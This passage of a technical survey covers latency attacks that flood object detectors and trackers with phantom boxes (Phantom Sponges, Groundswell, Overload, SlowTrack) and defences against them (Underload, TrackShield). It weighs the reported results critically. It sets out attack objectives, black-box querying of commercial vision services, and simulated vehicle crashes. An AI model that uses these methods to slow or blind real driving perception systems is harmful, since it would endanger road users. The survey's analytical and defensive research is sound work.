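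| Height after resizing, as a share of the original | Candidates | NMS time | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resizing | 14,061 | 11.2 ms | 41.5% |
| 65% to 80% | 569 | 1.1 ms | 75.8% |
| 80% to 95% | 3,882 | 1.8 ms | 70.2% |
| 105% to 120% | 8,393 | 3.3 ms | 49.8% |
| 120% to 135% | 7,147 | 3.1 ms | 47.0% |

Squeezing the image to between 65% and 80% of its height brought NMS back to 1.1 milliseconds, the time it takes on clean images, although the detector still missed about a quarter of the original objects. Resizing probably distorts the fine pattern that pushed the candidates' scores above the threshold, since the number of candidates had already fallen from 14,061 to 569 before NMS began. Schoof and colleagues suggest that the squeezed boxes overlap more, so NMS deletes them sooner, but that cannot be the main reason because it would not explain the drop before NMS.

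The defence also loses some detections when there is no attack. The nearly blank pattern in the earlier table gives a rough estimate of how many. On the small model, recall with that pattern was 98.8% without resizing, 92.1% when the image shrank slightly and 90.2% when it shrank more. So the defence may lower recall on ordinary frames by 7 to 9 percentage points, measured against what the detector finds at full size.

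Schoof and colleagues chose random scaling so that an attacker couldn't prepare for one fixed size. But an attacker who knows about the defence could compute the pattern over many random sizes, as Daedalus did for its printed poster. The team did not test this, so the 90% reduction applies only to an attacker who doesn't expect the resizing.

### Groundswell: keeping phantoms out of the middle

Groundswell, the attack in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2026), preserves the original objects by confining the perturbation to parts of the image where objects are rare. It does not use L_keep, which compares the boxes for the clean and attacked images and takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of boxes.

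The Groundswell team first found that more than 71% of the objects in 2,000 BDD images appeared in a horizontal band covering the middle 30% of the picture. Groundswell leaves such a band untouched and perturbs only the areas above and below it, a method the team call Regional Perturbation Balance.

The attacker sets a target for the share of original objects inside the band. In each round, the program calculates the current share and expands the band if that share is below the target. If the share is above the target, the program shrinks the band, which leaves more room for phantoms. The band settled at about 40% of the image with a target of 80%, and at about 10% with a target of 20%. The rest of the loss closely resembles that of Phantom Sponges, with one term that raises scores to the threshold and another that shrinks boxes.

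The team compared the attacks on YOLOv5s with ε = 70, using an NVIDIA RTX 3090:

| Attack | Candidates | NMS time | Whole frame | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 101 | 1.7 ms | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| Groundswell, target 0% | 19,000 | 30.7 ms | 41.4 ms | 18.1% |
| Phantom Sponges, λ₃ = 0 | 18,900 | 26.2 ms | 39.8 ms | 18% |
| Groundswell, target 40% | 17,300 | 23.8 ms | 38.4 ms | 38.2% |
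| Phantom Sponges, λ₃ = 0.2 | 15,500 | 16.9 ms | 29.3 ms | 45.6% |
| Groundswell, target 80% | 13,000 | 11.6 ms | 24.0 ms | 64.3% |
| Phantom Sponges, λ₃ = 0.3 | 13,300 | 12.8 ms | 24.9 ms | 62.9% |

Groundswell makes nearly the same trade-off between recall and processing time as Phantom Sponges. It takes 24.0 milliseconds per frame at about 64% recall, compared with 24.9 milliseconds at about 63% for Phantom Sponges. Its main advantage is in preparation, where one pass through the training data takes about 50 seconds instead of 250 and processor use falls from 96% to 48%. Over the 100 passes in the experiments, this saves more than five hours. But the attacker computes the pattern only once, so faster preparation makes little difference to what the finished attack can do.

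Protecting an area does not fully protect the objects in it. With the 80% target, the band contains about 80% of the original objects, but recall is only 64.3%. Even if every surviving object lies inside the band, the detector lost at least about a fifth of the objects there. The network combines information from a wide area around each object, which may explain why changes outside the band affect detections inside it.

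For the strongest setting, Xia and colleagues write that the number of candidates rose more than 300-fold and that running time grew by about 250%. Their table gives smaller figures, from which Gu and colleagues calculate that candidates rose about 188-fold and that a frame took 2.7 times as long (a 170% increase).

Xia and colleagues use 30 milliseconds as the limit for perception in highly automated driving, although Gu and colleagues point out that no single limit applies to all such vehicles. On the RTX 3090, the two Groundswell settings that exceed 30 milliseconds leave at most 38% of the original objects. The setting with 64% recall stays under 30 milliseconds on that processor and on two other graphics processors, where frames took 29.3 and 19.2 milliseconds.

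Newer detectors with fewer candidates slowed down less. With the 80% target and a pattern computed for YOLOv8s, the time per frame rose from 12.8 to 14.2 milliseconds, and recall was 69.6%. On YOLOv11s, the time rose from 15.3 to 18.7 milliseconds, and recall was 50.1%. Even when the attack did not protect any objects, it added less than 6 milliseconds per frame on either model.

Xia and colleagues propose putting the pattern on a camera lens sticker or projecting it onto a surface in front of the vehicle. They tested it only by changing image files, and they write in their accompanying notes that the patterns are "not optimized for physical-world deployment". Lighting could greatly weaken the effect. When they simulated dimmer light by darkening the images by 20% of the full brightness range, a standard pattern produced 6,132 candidates instead of 15,505. Training the pattern on images of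 varying brightness raised the number in the darkened images to 9,555 but lowered it by about 1,100 in normal light. Camera position matters too, because a different height or tilt could move the real objects out of the protected band.

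## Overload, and a detector trained to resist it

Phantom Sponges and its successors raise confidence scores, and most also shrink the phantom boxes or reduce their overlap so that NMS deletes fewer. In *Overload*, Chen and colleagues measured how much delay the surviving boxes add, found that it is small, and built an attack that only raises scores. The paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024, and a defence named Underload appeared there in 2025.

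### What NMS time depends on

Let C be the number of candidate boxes that enter NMS and B the number that survive it. Chen and colleagues model the running time as

T = s × (C² + B × C),

where s is a constant that depends on the device. The first term is the cost of computing the IoU of every pair of boxes. The second is the cost of checking for duplicates of each box that NMS keeps.

B cannot exceed C, so the second term, B × C, can at most double the total. For the attacked image mentioned earlier, with 24,000 candidates and 2,250 survivors, C² is 576 million and B × C is 54 million, less than a tenth of the total. If all 24,000 candidates had survived, the predicted time would have been 1.8 times as long. With 12,000 candidates and the same 2,250 survivors, the predicted time would have been almost three quarters shorter.

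The formula comes from timing NMS with artificial boxes on a Jetson NX, a compact NVIDIA computer. The team compared identical boxes, where NMS keeps only one, with randomly placed boxes and with a setting where NMS deletes nothing. Increasing the number of boxes made NMS up to 20 times slower. For a fixed number of boxes, keeping all of them took only about twice as long as keeping one.

Terms that reduce overlap also increase the memory or time an attack needs. The team's own attack ran out of memory on a 32-gigabyte graphics processor when they added a penalty on the IoU of every pair of boxes. A penalty on box area raised the time for a batch of 16 images from 180 to 240 seconds and did not improve the attack at any weight they tried.

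### An attack on confidence scores alone

Overload maximises the sum of F(x) over all candidates. For a candidate below the confidence threshold, x is its objectness times its class score, and above the threshold it is objectness alone. F can be any increasing function, but the choice matters a lot. The slope of F at x determines how strongly the attack pushes up that candidate's score. The table shows the results for YOLOv5s on the image with the median running time.

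| F(x) | Slope at x = 0.01 | Slope at x = 0.9 | Candidates | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log x | 100 | 1.1 | 22,273 | 167.4 ms |
| tanh x | 1.0 | 0.5 | 19,677 | 192.1 ms |
| −log(1 − x) | 1.0 | 10 | 10,955 | 26.6 ms |
| x²/2 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 6,934 | 21.4 ms |

The two successful functions raise low scores more strongly than high ones. The other two act mostly on candidates that have already passed the filter, where a higher score adds no delay.

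The team also noticed that phantoms tend to crowd into a few parts of the image. Their remedy, spatial attention, divides the image into a grid and counts the candidates in each cell. It then perturbs cells less if they are already dense or the attack is no longer adding boxes there, so the other cells are perturbed relatively more.

Spatial attention strengthened the attack much more on YOLOv5n, the smallest version, than on YOLOv5s. On YOLOv5s, it raised the median number of candidates per image from 22,273 to 24,000, close to the maximum of 25,200, and the time from 209.6 to 217.8 milliseconds. On YOLOv5n, the median rose from 16,755 to 22,363 candidates and the time more than doubled, from 59.3 to 128.9 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues recommend a 5 by 5 grid, but their evidence for that size is weak. A 20 by 20 grid produced a higher median number of candidates, and the table lists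 nearly identical numbers for both models, which looks like a copying error.

Overload takes about 11 seconds to compute the perturbation for one image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with more than 14 minutes for Daedalus. That is still far too slow for live video, where each frame would need its own perturbation. Overload suits an attacker who can submit prepared images to a shared service, where each image that is slow to process also delays the requests queued behind it.

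Working on one image at a time also allows a smaller perturbation. Overload produced about 20,000 candidates and kept 44% recall at ε = 15, whereas Phantom Sponges needed ε = 70 for 19,000 candidates and kept 18%. But Phantom Sponges uses a universal pattern that has to work on every frame, which is harder, so we can't conclude from these figures that Overload's objective is better by that margin.

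### Ten times slower on a small computer

The main test used 1,000 COCO images on the Jetson NX. The attack raised the median time per image, including the network and NMS, from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds for YOLOv5s and from 11.5 to 128.9 milliseconds for YOLOv5n. More than 90% of the attacked images produced over 20,000 candidates for NMS in YOLOv5s, and more than 60% did in YOLOv5n.

A second test ran the images through a complete pipeline and varied the share that were attacked:

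| Share of images attacked | YOLOv5s | YOLOv5n |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23 ms (43.5 frames a second) | 20 ms (50.0) |
| 25% | 81 ms (12.3) | 56 ms (17.8) |
| 50% | 136 ms (7.3) | 92 ms (10.8) |
| 75% | 180 ms (5.5) | 114 ms (8.8) |
| 100% | 230 ms (4.3) | 135 ms (7.4) |

An attacker who controls only one image in four can therefore cut the throughput of YOLOv5s by more than two thirds.

Larger graphics processors suffered less. The same pipeline slowed from 16 to 54 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A100, from 14 to 52 on an A10 and from 11 to 62 on a GTX 1080 Ti, which is between three and six times. All three would miss a 33.3-millisecond deadline. (The EVADE retest judged such delays harmless on graphics processors because it allowed applications 100 to 500 milliseconds.)

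### How well the cost model fits

Chen and colleagues checked their model by changing the IoU threshold of NMS. A threshold of 0 deletes every box that overlaps a better one, and a threshold of 1 deletes nothing, so the number of survivors changes while the attack stays the same. These are the images with the median running time:

| IoU threshold | YOLOv5s: entering, surviving | Time | YOLOv5n: entering, surviving | Time |
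|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,579, 550 | 200.0 ms | 21,423, 660 | 52.1 ms |
| 0.45 (default) | 24,000, 2,250 | 217.8 ms | 22,363, 2,315 | 128.9 ms |
| 0.80 | 24,345, 12,504 | 234.7 ms | 21,440, 10,020 | 60.5 ms |
| 1 | 24,381, 24,381 | 245.4 ms | 19,231, 19,231 | 139.2 ms |

On YOLOv5s, the number of surviving boxes rose 44-fold but the time rose by only 23%, even less than the formula predicts. This supports leaving overlap out of the attack. The YOLOv5n times are erratic. Raising the threshold from the default to 0.80 left four times as many boxes but cut the time by more than half. For the slowest YOLOv5n images, however, the times were between 235 and 259 milliseconds at all four thresholds.

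The formula is much less reliable for predicting how long a particular image will take. In the main test, one YOLOv5s image with 23,112 candidates took 122.2 milliseconds and another with 24,859 took 293.8, while the formula predicts a difference in NMS time of about 16%. It also underestimates the growth between moderate and heavy floods. The image with 10,955 candidates in the first table took about 10 milliseconds longer than a clean one, and the image with 24,000 took about 200 milliseconds longer, a 20-fold difference where the formula predicts a fivefold one.

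Some of this is probably measurement noise. The supplement contains two sets of results for Overload with the log function and no spatial attention. The candidate and survivor counts are identical in both, but the median time is 167.4 milliseconds in one and 209.6 in the other.

Whether a flood does damage still depends on the number of candidates. On this device, an image with 11,000 candidates comfortably met the 33.3-millisecond deadline, while nearly all images with more than 23,000 missed it by a wide margin. So a defence may succeed without removing every phantom.

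### Attacking a model the attacker cannot see

All of these results assume white-box access. Overload images made for one YOLOv5 model did not work on others in the same family. Overload suggests that they may not transfer because of how these networks combine features from several resolutions. As with Phantom Sponges, optimising against several known models at once worked better. Images made for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5s together produced a median of about 14,800 candidates on YOLOv3 and 22,800 on YOLOv5s, although YOLOv5s then took 132.7 milliseconds instead of 217.8.

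In *Steal Now and Attack Later*, the same group (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tried to attack a detector without knowledge of the target. A detector's users see only the final boxes, so an attacker cannot tell which rejected candidates came close to the threshold. The group gets around this by collecting material in advance. The title alludes to spies who store encrypted messages in the hope of decrypting them later.

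The attacker first runs a detector of their own on public photographs and saves the fragments it reports as objects, whether or not the labels are right. They then divide the target image into a grid and paste fragments into cells that contain few detections. One response from the target model shows which fragments in the whole grid it detected. Finally, the attacker fades the fragments towards the original image until every colour value is within the permitted distance of the original, and replaces those that the model no longer detects. The attack may use up to 4,000 queries per image.

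The team tested 100 images and counted an attack as successful if it added more than 20 objects. Here ε is the largest change to any one colour value, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

| Target | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 24 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 8% | 15% | 42% | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2% | 10% | 21% | 35% |
| DETR | 1% | 7% | 13% | 29% |
| Google's vision service | 0% | 0% | 11% | 15% |
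| Microsoft's Azure vision service | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With fragments from a different set of photographs, the success rate on Google's service reached 18% at ε = 32. Changes of that size are an eighth of the full range and are often visible. The attack produces many small objects, so it could not work on Azure, which discards objects smaller than 5% of the image. White-box attacks met the same criterion every time with smaller perturbations.

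The result on Google's service shows that an outsider can plant phantom objects in a commercial system, but not that they can slow it down. The experiments relied on the assumption that more objects take longer to process, without measuring response times. Twenty extra boxes would not noticeably slow NMS, and DETR, on which the attack sometimes succeeded, does not use NMS.

The paper puts the average cost of an attack below one dollar. Google charged $1.50 per thousand requests, so the full 4,000 queries would have cost $6, and the lower average must be based on fewer queries or on a model run on the attacker's own computer. The attack is also weaker against a service that shrinks its images, because shrinking destroys the fine detail of the perturbation.

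### Underload: finding each device's limit

Chen and colleagues proposed three defences against Overload: a time limit, a cap on the number of boxes entering NMS, and training the detector to resist the attack. They warned that some software skips the remaining images in a batch once the time limit is reached. Wang and colleagues doubted that one cap could suit every application, because a high cap lets phantoms through and a low one loses real objects in crowded scenes. They chose training and named their method Underload.

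The team first measured how long each step of NMS takes. In the version they studied, the graphics processor sorts the boxes and computes their overlaps, then sends the results to the main processor, which removes the duplicates. On Jetson computers, which have few graphics cores, the overlap calculations take most of the time. On desktop graphics cards, copying data between the two processors takes longer than the calculations. A faster graphics processor therefore reduces the delay but does not remove it. Both Phantom Sponges and Overload pushed processing time past 33.3 milliseconds even on an A100 in a shared cloud, which the team attributes partly to other users competing for memory bandwidth.

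The number of boxes at which NMS time starts to climb depends on the device. To work out how many boxes a device can handle before a deadline, Wang and colleagues add the two costs:

NMS time = α × C² / S + β × C / W.

Here S is the speed at which the device computes overlaps, W is the bandwidth between the processors, and α and β are scaling factors. If the deadline is T and the network takes time N, NMS must finish within T − N. Solving for C gives the largest number of boxes that the device can handle:

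C_max = (S / 2α) × [√(β²/W² + 4α(T − N)/S) − β/W].

The paper prints this solution with a minus sign inside the square root and without the final β/W. In that form, a later deadline would lower the limit instead of raising it. The limit determines when the training procedure stops, so anyone reproducing the method needs the corrected version.

### Training on attacked backgrounds

Adversarial training repeatedly perturbs training images and teaches the network to give correct answers anyway. Running a full latency attack at every step would tie the training to that attack's objective, so Wang and colleagues looked for a substitute among the detector's ordinary training losses.

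They chose the objectness loss, which penalises a high objectness score where there is no object and a low score where there is one. For an empty region, the penalty is −log(1 − objectness), which rises from 0.01 at an objectness of 0.01 to 2.3 at 0.9. A perturbation that increases this loss therefore tends to create phantoms in the background, much as Overload does. The team compared the network's outputs under these perturbations with its outputs under Overload, using a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. The scores were between 0.875 and 0.95 for most images. For perturbations based on the classification loss, they were between 0 and 0.2.

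The team also found that phantoms appear in the background before they appear on real objects, and that fewer pixels need to change to create them there. Underload therefore masks each real object and perturbs only the area outside the masks. Training starts with masks as large as the objects. If the trained model still produces too many candidates for the device, the masks shrink so that the perturbation covers more of the image, and training starts again.

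Larger masks preserve more accuracy on clean images but leave more phantoms. Accuracy under attack was highest on PASCAL VOC when the masks were about 90% of the size of the objects. The team had expected this accuracy to fall steadily as the masks grew. They suggest that small masks add little because a phantom rarely fits in the space they expose.

A further experiment showed that the scene affects which phantoms are easy to make. An attack produced more false cars than false boats on a racetrack, and the reverse on a beach. A defender who knows where a camera will operate could focus training on the classes that suit that setting.

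### Speed recovered, accuracy lost

Wang and colleagues report that Underload raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX. Their supplement gives times for YOLOv5s after conversion to TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running networks faster:

| Device | Standard model, clean | Standard model, Overload | Underload model, Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4070 Ti Super | 6.3 ms | 28.6 ms | 6.3 ms |
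| GTX 1650 Ti laptop | 14.1 ms | 64.9 ms | 14.0 ms |
| Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 ms | 87.7 ms | 19.9 ms |
| Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 ms | 418.5 ms | 31.0 ms |

The defence removed almost all of the delay on all four devices. Overload slowed YOLOv8s much less, adding between 1.1 and 3.5 milliseconds, although Chen and colleagues had shown that the attack can push nearly all of that model's 8,400 candidates past the filter.

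Training the detector to resist Overload makes it less accurate on ordinary images. The scores below are mean average precision, counting a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

| YOLOv5s | PASCAL VOC | COCO | Berkeley DeepDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, clean | 73.3% | 51.3% | 50.7% |
| Underload, clean | 68.9% | 43.6% | 34.6% |
| Standard model, Overload | 4.5% | 7.9% | 4.7% |
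| Underload, Overload | 53.3% | 36.7% | 26.5% |

The paper's text highlights an accuracy loss of 4.4 percentage points on PASCAL VOC. On Berkeley DeepDrive's driving images, the loss is 16.1 points, nearly a third of the standard model's accuracy. For YOLOv8s, it is 14.1 points. A carmaker would have to accept many more errors on every journey to protect against an attack that may never happen.

Focusing on the background also helps least on driving images. Wang and colleagues compared Underload with two earlier forms of adversarial training for detectors. On PASCAL VOC, the better of the two scored 57.7% on clean images, 11 points below Underload. On Berkeley DeepDrive, it scored 34.0%, compared with 34.6% for Underload, and the differences under attack were less than one point.

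Underload may not have been tested against Overload at full strength. Chen and colleagues reported that Overload reduced accuracy on COCO to below 0.1% at ε = 15. In Wang and colleagues' tests on PASCAL VOC, the undefended model still scored 66.1% under Overload at ε = 20, and fell to 4.5% only at ε = 70. The different images may explain part of this gap, but Wang and colleagues may also have optimised the attack less thoroughly.

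The team also did not try an attack adapted to the defence. They tested Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and Overload with the attacks' original objectives, although their illustrations suggest that they recomputed the perturbations for the defended models. An attacker who knew about Underload might, for example, concentrate on the object regions that the masks had shielded during training. Gu and colleagues conclude that none of the defences in their survey had faced an adaptive latency attack on the detector. They do describe a test on a related system that sends difficult images from a small device to the cloud. Adaptive attacks on that system defeated all twelve image-preprocessing defences.

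Even without an adaptive attacker, Underload does not guarantee that every frame meets its deadline. The training procedure compares the device's limit with the average number of candidates, which individual frames can exceed. Capping the number of candidates just before the overlap calculations would limit the work on every frame but could discard real objects. Gu and colleagues found no study that measured how NMS time under attack changes with such a cap.

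## SlowTrack: overloading the tracker behind the detector

A cap on candidate boxes limits the work in a single frame, but some work carries over from one frame to the next. In a vehicle, the detector passes its boxes to a tracker, which keeps recently detected objects in memory. In *SlowTrack* (2023, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2024), Ma, Wang and colleagues designed a flood that fills this memory with nonexistent objects.

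### Linking boxes into tracks

A detector examines each frame separately, so it cannot tell whether a car is the same one as in the frame before, or how fast it is moving. A tracker works this out by linking boxes into tracks, one for each object. Most trackers follow a scheme called tracking by detection. A simple and influential example is SORT, from *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016). For every frame, it goes through five steps:

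1. Predict where each tracked object should be now. SORT uses a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating position and speed from noisy measurements, and assumes constant speed.
2. Match the predictions to the new detections. The tracker fills in a cost matrix with one row per track and one column per detection. In SORT, a larger IoU between the predicted and detected boxes means a lower cost. The tracker then picks the set of pairs with the lowest total cost and rejects any pair that overlaps too little.
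3. Update each matched track with the position of its detection.
4. Create a new track for each unmatched detection. The new track is on probation until further detections confirm it.
5. Retire tracks that have gone unmatched for too long.

Choosing the best set of pairs is harder than giving each track its best detection. Suppose track 1 has an IoU of 0.7 with detection A and 0.6 with detection B, while track 2 has 0.6 with A and 0.2 with B. Taking the best pair first (track 1 with A) leaves track 2 with B, for a total IoU of 0.9. Pairing track 1 with B and track 2 with A gives 1.2. SORT finds the set of pairs with the highest total using the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows quickly with the size of the matrix.

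SORT deletes a track after one missed frame. Bewley and colleagues noted that early deletion "aids efficiency", and SORT processed 260 frames a second on one processor core. But a pedestrian who passes behind a van gets a new identity when they reappear. Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, kept unmatched tracks for up to 30 frames and also compared objects' appearance. Identity switches fell from 1,423 to 781.

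ByteTrack, the tracker in several of the experiments below, also keeps lost tracks for 30 frames. As Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe in *ByteTrack*, it first matches high-confidence boxes to all tracks, including lost ones. It then tries to match low-confidence boxes to the remaining tracks, because a low score often means an object is partly hidden.

### How false tracks add up

With M tracks and N detections, the cost matrix has M × N entries. Gu and colleagues write in their survey that the time to choose which tracks and detections to pair can grow with the cube of the larger of M and N, although this is a coarse upper bound.

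In a hypothetical street scene, a system detects and tracks ten real objects. An attacker adds five phantom boxes to every frame, always in new places so that none matches an existing track. The tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames and, for simplicity, has no probation period.

| Frame of the attack | Tracks at the start | Detections | Matrix entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 | 10 | 100 |
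| 1st | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| 2nd | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| 11th | 60 | 15 | 900 |
| 31st and later | 160 | 15 | 2,400 |

After one second of video at 30 frames a second, the matrix is 24 times its original size, and it stays there because old phantoms expire as fast as new ones arrive. The detector never returns more than 15 boxes per frame, so a limit of 20 would have no effect. If the tracker deleted tracks after one missed frame, as SORT does, the matrix would never exceed 225 entries.

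### Why attackers turned to the whole pipeline

Trackers compensate for most of a detector's mistakes. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, examined a recommended configuration for video at 30 frames a second, in which the tracker accepts a new object only after it appears in 6 frames and keeps a track for 60 frames without a match. An attack on the detector must therefore hide a tracked car for 60 consecutive frames to make it disappear. If the attack works on 98% of frames, independently of one another, it has only about a 30% chance of hiding the car in all 60.

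Jia and colleagues found it much easier to attack the link between the detector and the tracker. They moved a car's detected box slightly, so that the tracker estimated a false speed and its track drifted away from the real car. Attacking three frames was enough for nearly 100% success, compared with at most 25% for attacks aimed only at detection.

Phantom floods face similar obstacles. Phantoms that flicker from frame to frame may never pass the tracker's probation period, and detection software often limits the number of boxes it returns. Ma and colleagues therefore designed SlowTrack to attack the detector and tracker together. A tracker tolerates missed detections by retaining objects that are no longer detected, and SlowTrack exploits this.

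### Two stages and three losses

SlowTrack assumes white-box access to the detector and a fixed limit on the number of boxes the detector returns. If that limit is 500 and tracks last for 30 frames, the tracker could accumulate up to 30 × 500 = 15,000 tracks. Comparing them with 500 new boxes requires a matrix with 7.5 million entries, 30 times as many as for 500 tracks.

In the first stage, the attack creates tracks by dividing the image into regions and making phantoms appear in one region for long enough to pass probation, then moving to the next. Trackers of this kind match largely by position, so boxes in a new region don't match the existing tracks, and the tracker creates new tracks for them. In the second stage, the attack keeps those tracks from expiring. It returns to each region in time for new phantoms to match the lost tracks there and restart their countdown.

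SlowTrack says that the attacker need not know the tracker's exact parameters, but its scheduling algorithm takes the probation and retention periods as inputs. An attacker who overestimates the retention period would return to the tracks after the tracker had deleted them.

The perturbation minimises

λ₁ × L_score + λ₂ × L_area + λ₃ × L_match,

plus a penalty on its own size. As in Phantom Sponges, the first two terms raise confidence scores to the threshold and shrink the phantom boxes. L_match measures the distance between the phantoms and the lost tracks they are meant to revive. Because L_match can require many comparisons, the first stage instead reuses one perturbation for all frames that need the same phantoms.

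The team tested each term's contribution by removing one at a time from the attack on SORT with YOLOv5. The full attack increased total pipeline time by 50.9 times its clean value. The increase was 38.3 times without L_match and 34.0 without L_area, and there was no increase without L_score. Shrinking the boxes helps because smaller boxes overlap less, so more survive NMS and reach the tracker.

### Measured delays

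Ma and colleagues tested four pipelines, built around the trackers SORT, FairMOT, ByteTrack and BoT-SORT. They ran the tests on three desktop graphics cards, using pedestrian videos from the MOT17 benchmark and ten driving videos from Berkeley DeepDrive. On average, the attack made the tracking stage 453.8 times slower and the whole pipeline 28.4 times slower. The second figure is much smaller because tracking normally takes only a small part of the total time.

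FairMOT on the driving videos accounts for much of the first average, with slowdowns between 1,573 and 2,648. The other 21 combinations of tracker, dataset and graphics card average 210. The paper also reports a pipeline delay 2.9 times that of earlier attacks, but by the averages in its results table, SlowTrack's delay was about 1.6 times that of Overload and 3.3 times that of Phantom Sponges. Overload slowed the pipeline by 17.4 times on average and Phantom Sponges by 8.6.

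A newer graphics card did not reliably reduce the delay. Under attack, SORT with YOLOv5 took 847 milliseconds per frame on a Titan V, 1,082 on an RTX 2080 Ti and 1,018 on an RTX 3090. Even the shortest of these is about 25 times the 33.3-millisecond deadline.

### Simulated crashes

The team tested whether such delays would affect a car's driving by running Baidu Apollo, a complete software stack for autonomous driving, in the LGSVL simulator. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car came to a junction with a stop sign. They ran each scenario ten times for every combination of attack and tracker. The table gives the processing time per frame for MOT17 on the RTX 2080 Ti, followed by the number of crashes in the 20 simulated runs.

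| Tracker | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT with YOLOv5 | 199 ms, 3 crashes | 411 ms, 7 | 1,082 ms, 19 |
| FairMOT | 359 ms, 4 | 914 ms, 8 | 1,731 ms, 20 |
| ByteTrack | 188 ms, 0 | 427 ms, 8 | 621 ms, 17 |
| BoT-SORT | 2,460 ms, 9 | 3,195 ms, 10 | 4,101 ms, 20 |

SlowTrack caused a crash in 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for the two earlier attacks together. (The paper's introduction gives 70% for SlowTrack, but the abstract and the results both give 95%.) Without an attack, the car never crashed.

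The team modelled the delay from their timing measurements and injected it into Apollo, without having the simulated car process any attacked images. The experiment therefore tested late results without the phantom objects and missed detections that would accompany them. *SlowTrack* also describes no fallback, such as slowing down when perception results stop arriving. A vehicle with a fallback might crash less often, but phantoms in the car's path might cause braking or accidents that this simulation could not show.

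Longer measured delays did not always come with more crashes. BoT-SORT took 2,460 milliseconds under Phantom Sponges and the simulated car crashed 9 times, while ByteTrack took 621 milliseconds under SlowTrack and the car crashed 17 times. The paper states that the simulation used the timings of SORT on the RTX 2080 Ti, but it lists separate crash rates for each tracker and does not explain how their delays differed. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a long delay can make this simulated car crash, but it can't be used to estimate how the risk rises with each extra millisecond.

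It is also unclear whether the attack would work on a real road, since the team computed the perturbations for recorded video. In a preliminary digital test, they confined the perturbation to a patch and slowed the pipeline by a factor of 82.3, compared with 50.9 for the ordinary version. They did not print the patch or place it in front of a camera.

### The attack on an embedded computer

Ma and colleagues left defences to future work. In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) remeasured the attack and proposed a defence. They ran the small version of the YOLOX detector with ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detector could return up to 500 boxes per frame.

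On one MOT17 street video, the attack raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7. Tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds, about 43 times as long, and the whole pipeline took about 4.5 times as long. For ByteTrack on MOT17, Ma and colleagues had reported slowdowns of 169 to 204 times for tracking and about 10 times for the pipeline.

Those results are compatible because the hardware, detector and attack were all different. Gu and colleagues used only the part of SlowTrack's released code that raises confidence scores, leaving out the loss terms for area and matching. Their experiment shows that a large flood can overwhelm a tracker on this device even without those terms. Because they set no limit on the size of the perturbation, it doesn't show that an inconspicuous one would do so.

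The attack also ruined the tracker's output. The usual score, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), is

1 − (false boxes + missed objects + identity switches) / real objects,

where each object counts once for every frame it appears in, as Adžemović (2025) explains in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*. There is no lower limit, because a tracker can report any number of false boxes. In 400 frames with 12,075 real boxes, the attack raised the false boxes from 1,175 to 189,508 and the missed objects from 3,860 to 8,263. MOTA fell from 57.57% to −1,544.08%. (The survey gives a fall from 57.19 to 1.08, but the error counts in *TrackShield* confirm the much lower figure.)

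### Limiting what enters the matching step

The detector's limit of 500 boxes is an emission cap, which limits what leaves a stage. It limits the number of columns in the cost matrix but lets rows accumulate. TrackShield adds an admission cap, which limits how many tracks and detections enter a computationally intensive stage.

ByteTrack matches in three rounds, the third of which deals with tracks still on probation. TrackShield sets separate limits for each round from the 99th percentile of the numbers seen in clean video, with a 1% margin. In the main experiment, the limits were 24 tracks and 20 detections, then 4 and 19, then 2 and 4. The tracker therefore compares at most

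24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairs per frame,

however many phantoms arrive. With about 1,678 tracks and 500 detections, a single full matrix would hold nearly 840,000 pairs.

Two further measures limit the number of tracks in memory. Both rely on a monitor that follows six quantities, including the number of tracks, how fast that number is growing and the share of tracks that find a match. The monitor uses counts instead of running times because running times vary with the device and its temperature. When a frame looks abnormal, TrackShield allows at most 15 new tracks. When at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, it also deletes any track with at least two of three warning signs: being new, having few matches and having low confidence.

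| Condition | Average tracks | Tracking time | 99th percentile of pipeline time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, limits on new tracks and deletion only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
| Attack, admission caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
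| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

The admission caps removed most of the delay but were not enough on their own to meet the deadline. A track that the caps exclude from matching stays in memory, and the tracker must still predict its position and update its record. In this version of ByteTrack, excluded active tracks never expire, so their number kept growing throughout the test, and a longer attack would have added more delay. Deleting suspicious tracks solved this problem.

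The team chose a 50-millisecond deadline because the pipeline already exceeded 33 milliseconds on clean video. The defended system narrowly met that deadline, as the slowest 1% of frames took at least 48.8 milliseconds.

They repeated the test on six more MOT17 videos. In five of them, the undefended attack multiplied the number of tracks by 100 to 201 times, and TrackShield cut the tracking time by a factor of 25 to 27. The attack largely failed on the remaining video, which started with the most tracks, and raised the count only from 41.5 to 50.2.

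### On time but nearly blind

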